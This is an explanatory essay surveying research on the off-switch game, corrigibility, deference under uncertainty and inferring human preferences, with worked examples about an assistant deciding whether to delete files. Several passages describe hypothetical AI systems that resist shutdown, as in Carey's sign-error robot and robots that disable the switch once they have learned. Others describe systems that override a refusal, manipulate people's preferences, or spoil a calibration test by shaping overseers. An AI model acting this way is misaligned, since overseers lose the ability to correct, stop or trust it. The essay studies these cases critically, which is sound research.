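*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a more general version of this decision. A robot tries to maximise a human's utility U from some action, but doesn't know what U is. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

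A robot that decides alone can get max(E[U], 0), the better of the average result of acting and the zero from stopping. If it defers to a human who allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, it gets

E[max(U, 0)]

Deferring is never worth less than deciding alone, before counting the interruption, because the human can reject the bad cases one by one, whereas a robot deciding alone has to accept or reject the whole gamble. In the file example at p = 0.8, deferring is worth 0.8 and deciding alone is worth 0. Subtracting 0.2 for the interruption leaves 0.6, as before.

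The advantage of deferring is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}

The left-hand term is the gain from deferring over stopping, and the right-hand term is the gain from deferring over acting. At p = 0.98 these are 0.98 and 0.18, and the gain over acting is slightly less than the utility lost by asking. The original game has no such loss, so the robot strictly prefers to defer as long as it assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, however confident it is that the action is good.

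The advantage of deferring grows with the robot's uncertainty. If its belief about U is a bell curve with mean 1, deferring gains 0.08 when the standard deviation is 1 and 0.40 when it is 2.

The result assumes that the human knows U and answers truthfully, and that consulting her has no downside. It also assumes that the robot considers the true U possible and assigns sensible probabilities, that it makes only one decision, and that her response is its only new source of information. *Human Control* (2023) gives related conditions under which a system that learns values provably follows shutdown requests. Two of these conditions are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what she has observed.

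### Why a choice probability is not enough

Deferring is valuable because the human's decision carries information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this value disappears if the robot treats her as part of the environment and assumes she allows the action with a fixed probability q, whatever U is. Her decision then carries no information about U, and deferring is worth q × E[U], which can't exceed max(E[U], 0).

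A reward model can run into a similar problem even if it predicts her choices correctly. Take two systems that both give a probability of 0.7 to her allowing a deletion:

- One is certain that the deletion's reward is 0.85 and that keeping the files has a reward of 0. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 70 per cent chance that she allows it. Deleting is worth 0.85, while deferring is worth 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.60, so the system should delete.
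- The other is 70 per cent confident that she wants the deletion, which would be worth 1, and 30 per cent confident that she doesn't, which would make it worth −1. Deleting is worth 0.4 and deferring 0.7, so this system should defer.

Both systems output 0.7, but the one that is certain of her reward can only treat her refusal as a mistake, while the one with a posterior over her preferences can use it to update that posterior. The value of asking her therefore can't be calculated from the choice probability alone. It requires a probability distribution over her preferences, which are fixed but unknown, and a model of how her answer depends on them.

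Frequencies can supply part of that distribution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who starts from market research about customers and then allows for each customer's noisy signals. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made the robot safer by increasing its incentive to defer, but it also made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

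### When the answer may be wrong

An overseer can press the wrong button or misunderstand the question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They model a less extreme human, who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring becomes

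Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows the action, π′ is how fast it rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is the robot's expected loss if her interventions were unrelated to U. Deferring is better when the robot is uncertain enough, and her choices respond to U strongly enough, to outweigh that loss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

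*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small chance of human error can make deferring worse than proceeding. In its example, Rob, an assistant, can book a hotel for Alice at once or defer to her. Rob's belief about the booking's value to her is spread evenly from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she answers wrongly with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

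A robot that defers has agreed to obey the answer, not just listen to it. Suppose ε is 2 per cent. If Alice refuses and Rob is free to ignore her, Rob would book anyway, because it estimates that booking is still worth about 2.8. She probably either dislikes the hotel only a little, or likes it a lot and answered wrongly.

The file example tolerates much more error, since an unwanted deletion does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good. At p = 0.8, asking beats keeping the files as long as the overseer's answers are wrong less than 23 per cent of the time. In Neth's hotel example, the typical mistake does little harm. But Neth points out that a similar example can be built for any error rate above zero by making the robot more confident.

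The decision also depends on how harmful each party's mistakes would be, not just on who is more often right. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the off-switch game to two yes-or-no unknowns, whether the human acts rationally and which option she prefers. Those two probabilities alone don't settle who should decide. Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent confident that the overseer wants the deletion, and her answers are right 90 per cent of the time. Deleting is worth 0.50, while asking and obeying is worth 0.61, even after a deduction for asking. Asking is better because her errors mostly make the assistant keep files that it could have deleted, which is the less harmful mistake.

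Neth's other argument is that a robot may not want the information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower an agent's expected utility, since the agent could always ignore it. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to look because the evidence could be misleading, and an agent with imprecise credences may also prefer not to look. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should doubt that it will always manage it. These are good reasons not to call deference guaranteed, but they don't show how often a real assistant would turn down a useful answer.

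Sometimes the overseer answers correctly but lacks information that the assistant has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) also uses an example about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1 or version 2 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. Running code that matches the operating system is worth 3 on version 1 and 5 on version 2. Running version 1 code on version 2 is worth −1, and running version 2 code on version 1 is worth −5 because the computer crashes.

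If the assistant always waits for her decision, the best average result is 1. If it runs version 1 code at once and waits only when it has version 2 code, the average rises to 1.75. So the best policy is sometimes to act without waiting for the human, even when she is perfectly rational. If the assistant could tell her which code it has, she could decide correctly every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either party can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. But giving the human more information, or allowing a limited amount of communication, sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

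### When the model is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that learns a human's preferences from her orders and may disobey them. If the robot's model is correct, acting on the posterior mean of her reward does at least as well on average as blind obedience, and better if she isn't perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

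The advantage can disappear when the robot's model of the human's preferences is wrong. In the simulations, the human chose among ten actions that differed in ten features. A robot whose model left out some of the features she cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and didn't stop it from eventually learning her preferences. The reward model that gave 0.7 to every folder had the more dangerous fault, a missing feature, because it couldn't represent the difference between financial records and other files.

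Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to check its model of human preferences. The robot obeys its first several orders, ten in their experiment. For each order, it works out which reward weights best explain the order and whether it would have chosen the same action using those weights. If the model has the right features, the robot would nearly always have chosen the same action. If its choices often differ from the orders, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

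*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault this check would miss. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and carries out the bad one whenever it selects either. The human keeps ordering the good action, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly but does the bad action each time, so if the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

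Carey's main example is a sign error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In 10 per cent of cases a programming mistake makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. This loses 2.5 units per game on average, more than the other cases can make up. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Hard-coding the robot to obey the button makes a positive average possible. For example, a human who orders the safe action, and then a shutdown if the robot disobeys, gets 0.9 on average. But the problem returns if the robot can avoid situations in which the button works. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

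These examples weaken the off-switch result considerably. The robot is uncertain only among the possibilities its designers gave it, so it can be certain of something false when the truth lies outside them. Neth makes a related complaint about priors. Designers made the robot uncertain partly because nobody could write down the correct reward function. But if the human's answers can be wrong, whether the robot obeys depends on its prior, which may be just as hard to specify.

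### When nothing is left to learn

*Problem of fully updated deference* raises a different objection. A system that defers because the overseer knows more about its target would do even better to learn the target by observing her. Once it has finished learning, it has no reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this as a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

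The mathematics supports the premise. As the robot's uncertainty shrinks, Δ goes to zero, and in the file example a second question after a truthful answer would cost 0.2 and gain nothing. That would be harmless if the system had learned correctly, but a system with a missing feature or a sign error also finishes learning, and is then just as confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that a robot able to get the information elsewhere might disable the switch, learn, and only then decide whether to act.

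*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. It calls work on corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction and shutdown, the strongest available reply to its own argument, and mentions Paul Christiano's suggestion that training that rewards deference could make deference stable. According to the paper, the reply fails only where the trained behaviour doesn't carry over to unfamiliar situations.

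Several proposals make obedience depend less on uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the agent ranks deference and keeping its off-switch available above its task, so no expected task value can outweigh them. Such an assistant would obey a command to stop deleting even if it were 99.99 per cent confident that the overseer was mistaken. The paper also proves that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent, so an obedient system can still be useless or harmful. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to a system that already tries to maximise the human's utility, and gives a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts updates.

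Other work keeps uncertainty but changes the role of the human's message. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier reformulation because its robot never learns what the human prefers. In the paper's own model, the human sends the robot a signal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. It seems right that an assistant can use its credence to decide whether a question is worth the interruption, but that a command to stop should work even when that credence is badly wrong.

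Researchers have also started to apply the mathematics to larger problems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when a system should call on human oversight if people have limited capacity to provide it. It describes Assistance Zero as the first scalable method for solving assistance games, which include the off-switch game. The method worked in a Minecraft setting with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

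### Lowering the reward instead of asking

During training, a developer can't ask an overseer about every output. Some developers instead reduce an output's reward when the reward model is uncertain about it. This discourages the assistant from exploiting the reward model's errors, since the highest reward estimates are often too high.

Hahami and colleagues show that three common rules are versions of one formula. Let r be the uncertain reward. Imagine an adversary who may replace the system's distribution for r with a worse one, but pays a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the original. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

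−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the formula heavily penalizes changing the distribution and gives the ordinary mean. When β is close to zero, it gives the lowest reward the system considers possible. If the distribution is a bell curve, it gives the mean minus σ²/(2β), which is the rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance. Reversing both minus signs in the formula produces an optimistic version, which raises the reward of uncertain outputs.

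In the deletion decision, with p = 0.98 and β = 10, the formula lowers the value of deleting from 0.80 to 0.66 but barely changes the value of asking, which stays at about 0.78. A cautious assistant would therefore ask, whereas an assistant that maximised expected value would delete. Caution raises the threshold for deleting from 0.978 to 0.987.

The variance rule can give absurd results for lopsided gambles like this one. With β = 0.05, it gives the deletion a value of −18.8, which is below the worst possible outcome of −9. The exact formula gives −8.8.

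Caution is also a poor substitute for asking, because a lower reward can prevent a bad deletion but doesn't help the assistant learn which deletions the overseer wants. At p = 0.92, deleting has an expected value of 0.2, but the cautious value with β = 10 is about −0.29. A cautious assistant that can't ask would therefore keep the files and get 0, while asking is worth 0.72.

Hahami and colleagues say cautious rules need a reward model that outputs a genuine distribution, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't produce. The model must also be calibrated, so that its variance is large where it really does lack information. Standard training works against calibration because it gives a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference the same label, so they suggest training with the Brier score on graded labels instead. They also note earlier findings that the worst-case rule can do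 worse than the plain mean when an ensemble is small or its members make similar mistakes.

Even if a system meets both prerequisites, we still need to know what its distribution describes. If the variance comes from disagreement among annotators, a cautious rule penalises outputs that people disagree about, including ones that this overseer would certainly like. For a decision about her, the variance should represent what the system doesn't know about her.

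*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to specify what an uncertainty estimate is for. On datasets with repeated human labels, some methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty ranked near the top on one test and near the bottom on another. The best score for deciding when to abstain combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, whereas the best score for finding where a model falls short of the ideal predictor uses only the epistemic part. The paper concludes that researchers must state which decision an estimate is meant to support. An assistant deciding whether to ask a user a question, for example, needs to know how much of its uncertainty the answer would remove.

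### Judging the whole procedure

A developer might choose whichever procedure works best without deciding what the assistant's numbers mean. A participant in the online dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* defends frequentism in roughly this way. On this view, an algorithm that turns data into an answer should be judged by how well it performs, whether or not its internal numbers are beliefs, and a Bayesian posterior is just one more algorithm to test. The participant argues that this attitude suits neural networks, which developers can run and measure, while exact Bayesian inference requires far too much computation.

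The other participant accepts much of this but objects that some situations are more likely than others, and that a good procedure should do better in the likely ones. Testing is also limited if an algorithm could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. They end by agreeing that a useful theory must describe algorithms that people can actually run and give guidance about which ones to build. In the comments, the statistician Radford Neal reports that Bayesian methods often work better on small and moderate problems, but not on large language models, where a close approximation is too hard to compute. He recommends checking even a Bayesian model's predictions on separate data.

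Another commenter raises Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which narrows the gap between the two camps. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. Roughly, and leaving aside complications with infinite sets, the theorem is that every admissible procedure is one that a Bayesian with some prior would choose.

In the file example, suppose the assistant can check whether an overseer has ever complained about clutter. Of the overseers who want the deletion, 90 per cent have complained, as have 30 per cent of those who don't. The table lists seven procedures, with the average result of each and the priors for which it is best.

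| Procedure | If she wants the deletion | If she doesn't | Best for priors of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 0 | 0 | below 0.08 |
| Ask after a complaint, otherwise keep | 0.72 | −0.06 | 0.08 to 0.64 |
| Always ask | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.64 to 0.94 |
| Delete after a complaint, otherwise ask | 0.98 | −2.84 | 0.94 to 0.997 |
| Always delete | 1 | −9 | above 0.997 |
| Keep after a complaint, otherwise ask | 0.08 | −0.14 | none |
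| Delete after a complaint, otherwise keep | 0.90 | −2.70 | none |

Keeping the files after a complaint and otherwise asking is plainly bad, because the opposite rule does better with both kinds of overseer. A random mix of two other procedures also beats the last one in the table, although no single row does better in both columns. If a developer used "always ask" in four cases out of ten, chosen at random, and "delete after a complaint, otherwise ask" in the other six, the averages would be 0.91 and −1.78, both better than the last procedure's.

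A developer who cares only about performance therefore has good reason to adopt a rule that some Bayesian would also choose. By the same theorem, if she lets the assistant delete after a complaint, she is acting as though at least 94 per cent of overseers wanted the deletion, even if she has never thought about a prior.

This lets the two camps agree on which procedures are worth considering, but not on what a probability is. The prior in the theorem can be a credence, a population frequency or a set of weights that makes the calculation work. The theorem also doesn't pick a prior. "Always delete" is admissible because no procedure does better for an overseer who wants every deletion, but it would be a terrible rule for most offices. A developer who judged each procedure by its worst result would choose "always keep", which never deletes anything. The theorem assumes that the developer can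 list the possible preferences, the chances of each kind of evidence and the value of each outcome, so it offers little help when a feature is missing or the overseer has no settled preference to discover.

In the simple case, the developer can choose using a frequency alone. If she knows that 80 per cent of overseers want such deletions and has no other relevant information, she should have the assistant always ask, which gives an average of 0.6. If she later learns that some group differs, she can use that group's share as the prior and read the table again. If the share is 0.5, for instance, the assistant should ask only the overseers who have complained and leave everyone else's files alone.

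## What if no fact settles what the overseer wants?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the overseer has a definite preference and that the assistant is uncertain what it is. That assumption fits an overseer who made up her mind about her files after losing a folder, but it is a bold one for many other things people want. It may be impossible to learn what she wants from her choices, and on some questions she may have no definite preference until somebody asks.

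### A thousand short reports

Each morning an overseer can open a one-page report or a ten-page one, and she always opens the short one. She may like short reports. Or she may prefer detail but be too rushed to read it. Bayes' rule compares the two explanations:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(her picks | likes short reports) / P(her picks | prefers detail but is rushed)

If both explanations make every pick certain, the fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is 1. An assistant that starts with a credence of 0.6 that she likes short reports still has that credence after a thousand mornings, even though it can predict her next pick perfectly. The 0.6 is still a credence about a fixed unknown, but it comes entirely from the prior.

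A quiet morning could distinguish the two explanations. If one morning in twenty is quiet, and someone who prefers detail would then open the long report, the second explanation gives each short pick a probability of only 0.95. Twenty short picks in a row would raise the credence in the first explanation from 0.6 to 0.81.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that knowing a person's whole policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, is not enough to determine what she values. The paper describes her by a reward function R, which scores how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all her skill, haste and bias. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π. For any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because a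 planner can ignore the reward function and always output π.

An overseer who picks short reports might value them and pick what she values. She might also value nothing and pick by rote, or detest short reports and always pick what she detests. Hedging gives a system little protection, because for any policy it follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

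The obvious reply is that simpler explanations deserve more credence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so that

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The doubly negated pair fits the overseer's behaviour whenever the original does, and its program is about as long. Even a small difference in length could matter, though. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten bits for the minus signs would make the negated pair about a thousand times less probable than the original. But which pair needs the extra bits depends on the programming language, and nothing in her behaviour favours one language over another.

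Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They call this part of the argument a conjecture, and it is the weakest step. If the overseer's brain really does apply an imperfect procedure to what she wants, a long explanation can still be the shortest one that generates her behaviour. The same reasoning may also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe, since one can "explain" all of physics by an empty starting state and a law that lists every event.

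*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why ties between theories matter more when the theories are about preferences. Its example is a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation will ever change the relative probability of the two theories, but this is harmless because they make the same predictions. Two accounts of the overseer's wishes can be just as hard to separate, but a system acting on one would write one-page reports and a system acting on the other would write ten-page ones. The paper seems right about the stakes, though it doesn't show that the sensible account is the longer one.

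### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that other people's wishes are unknowable. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes, so they must share assumptions that observation alone didn't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". One example is that people are at least roughly rational.

Looking inside the person might also help. In the paper's poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he is playing so confidently. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both explain the call. An observer could tell them apart by how she decides, if they could identify which part of that process estimates her chances and what evidence it uses. This is easy in a labelled program but very hard in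 a brain. Still, the example shows that there can be a fact about what someone wants even when her choices don't reveal it.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two tie-breaking assumptions. They trained a neural network to learn how simulated agents with built-in faults, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, planned their moves around a grid. In one version the network first saw tasks with known rewards, and in the other the researchers assumed that the agent was close to rational. Learning the faults could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong faults. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracies worsened the estimates by much more than learning the faults improved them.

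*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating people as rational can lead to worse inferences than keeping the prior, whereas an observer who models their irrationality correctly learns extra information from it. For example, an assistant that assumed the overseer was rational would move from 0.6 to near-certainty that she likes short reports. If she was rushed, it should have stayed at 0.6.

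In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest assuming that people make rational use of limited time and attention. A system would then expect rushed people to take shortcuts, and would give more weight to choices they made after longer thought. They say this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The approach is plausible for the rushed overseer, but it rules out the woman who always picks what she detests, because it assumes that people try to get what they value. That assumption is reasonable, but it is itself normative.

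It is unclear how many such assumptions a system would need. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes two scenarios. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would be enough for an algorithm to start treating psychology textbooks as information about what people want. In the pessimistic one, the labels don't generalise because some biases closely resemble tastes, and the algorithm goes on treating the textbooks as more human behaviour to predict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may already approximate the meaning of many evaluative words, which somewhat supports the optimistic scenario.

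A system doesn't always need to choose between the possible preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible reward functions may lead to the same outcome. For the reports, the assistant could write a one-page summary with the details attached. Suppose this is worth 0.9 to an overseer who likes short reports and 0.8 to one who prefers detail, while a report that is only short or only detailed is worth 1 if it suits her and 0 if it doesn't. The summary is then the best choice for any credence between 0.18 and 0.89 that she likes short reports, so an assistant whose credence stays at 0.6 loses little by never finding out.

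*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) constructs a more extreme case, in which the data show only that a certain policy is optimal. A system that adopts a reward function for which that policy is the only optimal one will make no error, whichever reward is the true one. A system that adopts an arbitrary reward function that fits the data may make the largest error possible. The first choice is safe only because the data guarantee that the policy is optimal, which they no longer do if the overseer might be choosing the opposite of what she values.

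### Old files and fuzzy concepts

Suppose the overseer asks the assistant to delete her old files. A file from ten years ago is old and one from last week isn't. She has no view about a file from fourteen months ago, and nothing in her past choices or her brain implies one.

Stuart Armstrong separates uncertainty from the known "fuzziness" of a concept. Knowing everything about the universe, logic and human brains would remove the uncertainty but leave the fuzziness. He compares the problem to image recognition, where a network draws a boundary between cats and dogs that nobody could have written down. An AI system might similarly draw its own boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. He thinks no Bayesian framework describes this well, because the system is making up a concept rather than discovering an existing boundary.

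If the assistant gives 0.8 to "this file is old", the figure may therefore be the degree to which "old" applies. Degrees and probabilities call for different decisions. If there is a 0.8 probability that the overseer wants a file gone, deleting it is a gamble, and a bad one with the earlier values. A file that is old to degree 0.8 involves no such gamble, because there is no hidden answer that could turn out to be no. The assistant might still ask her, but she would be deciding where to draw the line rather than reporting where it already was.

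In the same exchange, a critic asked whether the fuzziness would ever go away. If it didn't, the system would forever use resources on values that people might have but don't, and the critic thought the waste could be astronomical. Worse, the system might obstruct people who were trying to clarify their own values, because the clarified values would differ from its own. People would then need some way to correct it or shut it down, and its safety would depend mostly on that.

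Armstrong replied that the fuzziness might never be fully resolved, but that accepting a known loss could be better than the likely disaster of maximising the wrong thing, especially if extra resources have diminishing value. If a system splits 100 units of resources equally between two candidate values and only one turns out to matter, it loses half of what was possible when value rises in proportion to resources. When value rises with the square root of resources, the system achieves √50, or about 7.1, out of a possible 10, and loses only 29 per cent.

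The harm the critic describes can occur only if the overseer has actual values that the system fails to satisfy. If she has no view about a fourteen-month-old file, deleting it doesn't go against her values. But she could form a view next week, and a system with a permanently fuzzy target might then ignore it. The second half of the objection, about obstructing people who are making up their minds, therefore seems stronger than the first.

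People can also lack a preference between two clear options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, in which someone prefers neither option but doesn't value them equally either. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A small bonus on either side would decide the choice if the person valued the two equally, but it may not if they have a preferential gap.

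A single score for each option can't represent this, because either one score is higher or the two are equal. Tickets on a preference need changing too. For a steady overseer with definite preferences, the probabilities of "she prefers A" and "she prefers B" had to sum to 1. If she may have a gap, a coherent system could give them 0.5 and 0.3, leaving 0.2 for neither.

### Preferences that depend on the question

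*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that people often form preferences as they answer questions about them. People favour a medical treatment more when told the chance of survival than when told the equivalent chance of death. Their answers can also depend on the order of the questions, and on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After making a choice, people often value the option they took more highly than before, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

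If an overseer has not yet formed a preference, it is more natural to read the probability of her saying yes as a propensity than it would be if her preference were settled. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that she would say yes to "Delete these 40 files?" and a 0.5 chance that she would say yes to "Keep these 40 files?" Both probabilities can be correct, because she has no settled preference that her answers to the two questions would have to match.

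Preferences also change over longer periods, sometimes because of the system. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by giving a person a variable state of mind θ, with a reward function R_θ for each state. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

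In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. By his original standards the first showing is worth −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new standards each later showing is worth +100. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment, and plans more than two steps ahead, will always convert him. Judging everything by his original standards would prevent that, but it causes a problem in another example, adapted from Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. By Derek's original standards, an assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

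Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose standards count, including the person's standards at the start, at the end, at each moment, and as they would have developed without the system. Every rule either encourages influence that people might object to or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious rules accepts a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, and in Bob's case the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

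An assistant can also spoil a calibration test by changing overseers' preferences. Suppose half of all overseers like short reports, but an assistant assigns each overseer a 0.8 probability of liking them. It then shows the overseers only short reports until 80 per cent like them. If tested at that point, the assistant would appear perfectly calibrated. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar mistake, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the product. A developer could record preferences before the assistant acts, though asking about them might change them too.

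### Other targets

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. They propose that it instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. The assistant's 0.8 might then be its credence that those standards require asking before a deletion. If an office has a written rule about deletions, somebody could look up the answer. Without such a rule, "what a good assistant would do" may be as vague as the word "old".

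Later papers take different approaches. Kanwal and Tran would regulate how a system changes people's preferences over time, requiring among other things that people endorse the changes on reflection and that the system doesn't manipulate them. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) object to training systems on observed human behaviour before release. They list errors that a larger sample wouldn't remove, such as those caused by differences between people who decline to answer and those who respond. They prefer explicit axioms because, they argue, people are better at stating rational principles than at following them.

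That advantage may be small where people dispute the principles themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers.

### Three tickets on the same overseer

In the earlier example, the overseer always opens the short report, and the assistant has a credence of 0.6 that she likes short reports and 0.4 that she is merely rushed. A bet on "she wants short reports" needs a rule for what counts as winning. It could pay out according to her next choice, her considered judgement, or what an idealised version of her would want.

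| What settles the ticket | If she likes short reports | If she is rushed | Assistant's probability of "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her next choice, on a busy morning | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Her judgement after an afternoon comparing both kinds | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| What she would want with full information and unlimited time to think | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.44 |

The second probability is (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.20) = 0.65, and the others are calculated the same way. All three are correct for this assistant on this evidence, and they are consistent because they are probabilities of different things. A developer who reads the 0.98 as a credence about the overseer's considered judgement will be far too confident.

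Real settlement rules can disagree as well. Hannah Rose Kirk and co-authors, cited by Rodemann and colleagues, found that the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey. Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's post, sees such gaps as useful. People discount the future more heavily in what they do than in what they say they want, so comparing the two might help expose a bias, though someone would still have to decide which of the two was biased.

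The overseer's next choice is the easiest rule to apply, since the ticket pays out tomorrow morning. Her considered judgement takes an afternoon to obtain, and making the comparison may create the preference it was supposed to reveal. Nobody can observe her idealised judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann describe philosophical proposals for finding a person's true reward function, such as bringing her judgements into a stable balance with her principles, as "underdefined and disputed". Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing one reward function as correct requires a normative decision, which observing the overseer can't settle.

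### Tickets that never pay

The idealised judgement might not favour either kind of report. Suppose the assistant gives 0.44 to "short", 0.36 to "detailed" and 0.20 to no verdict, and a ticket pays $1 if the verdict is "short". If the ticket loses when there is no verdict, its fair price is 44 cents. If the seller instead refunds the price when there is no verdict, the fair price is 0.44/0.80 of a dollar, or 55 cents. The assistant's credences are the same in both cases, so the difference in price comes only from the refund rule.

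As the chance of a verdict shrinks, the refundable ticket becomes a less useful measure of belief. If the assistant is certain there will be no verdict, 1 cent and 99 cents are equally fair prices, since the buyer always gets the money back. For the same reason, no set of refundable bets could then show that a price was wrong.

If the overseer has a preference that her choices can't reveal, the assistant can still have a credence about it and use that credence to decide, for example, whether to write a summary with the details attached. The credence has to rest on a prior and some normative assumptions, and it can't be checked against a record of her choices. If no fact settles whether a fourteen-month-old file is old, the assistant can still have credences about related facts, such as whether she would be annoyed to find the file gone or whether most of her colleagues would call it old.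 Those credences can support a decision, although none of them is a credence that the file is old.

Propensities survive for events that will actually happen, such as her answer to a particular question in a particular wording.

Measuring calibration requires an outcome for every claim, so a developer must decide how to treat claims that have none. Suppose the assistant assigns 0.8 to each of 1,000 claims about what people want, and interviewers judge 640 true and 160 false, and find no answer for the other 200. If she leaves those 200 out, 80 per cent of the claims are true and the assistant is perfectly calibrated. Counting them as false lowers the share to 64 per cent, and counting each as half true gives 74 per cent. She should therefore choose the rule before she sees the results, and tell the assistant's users what it is.
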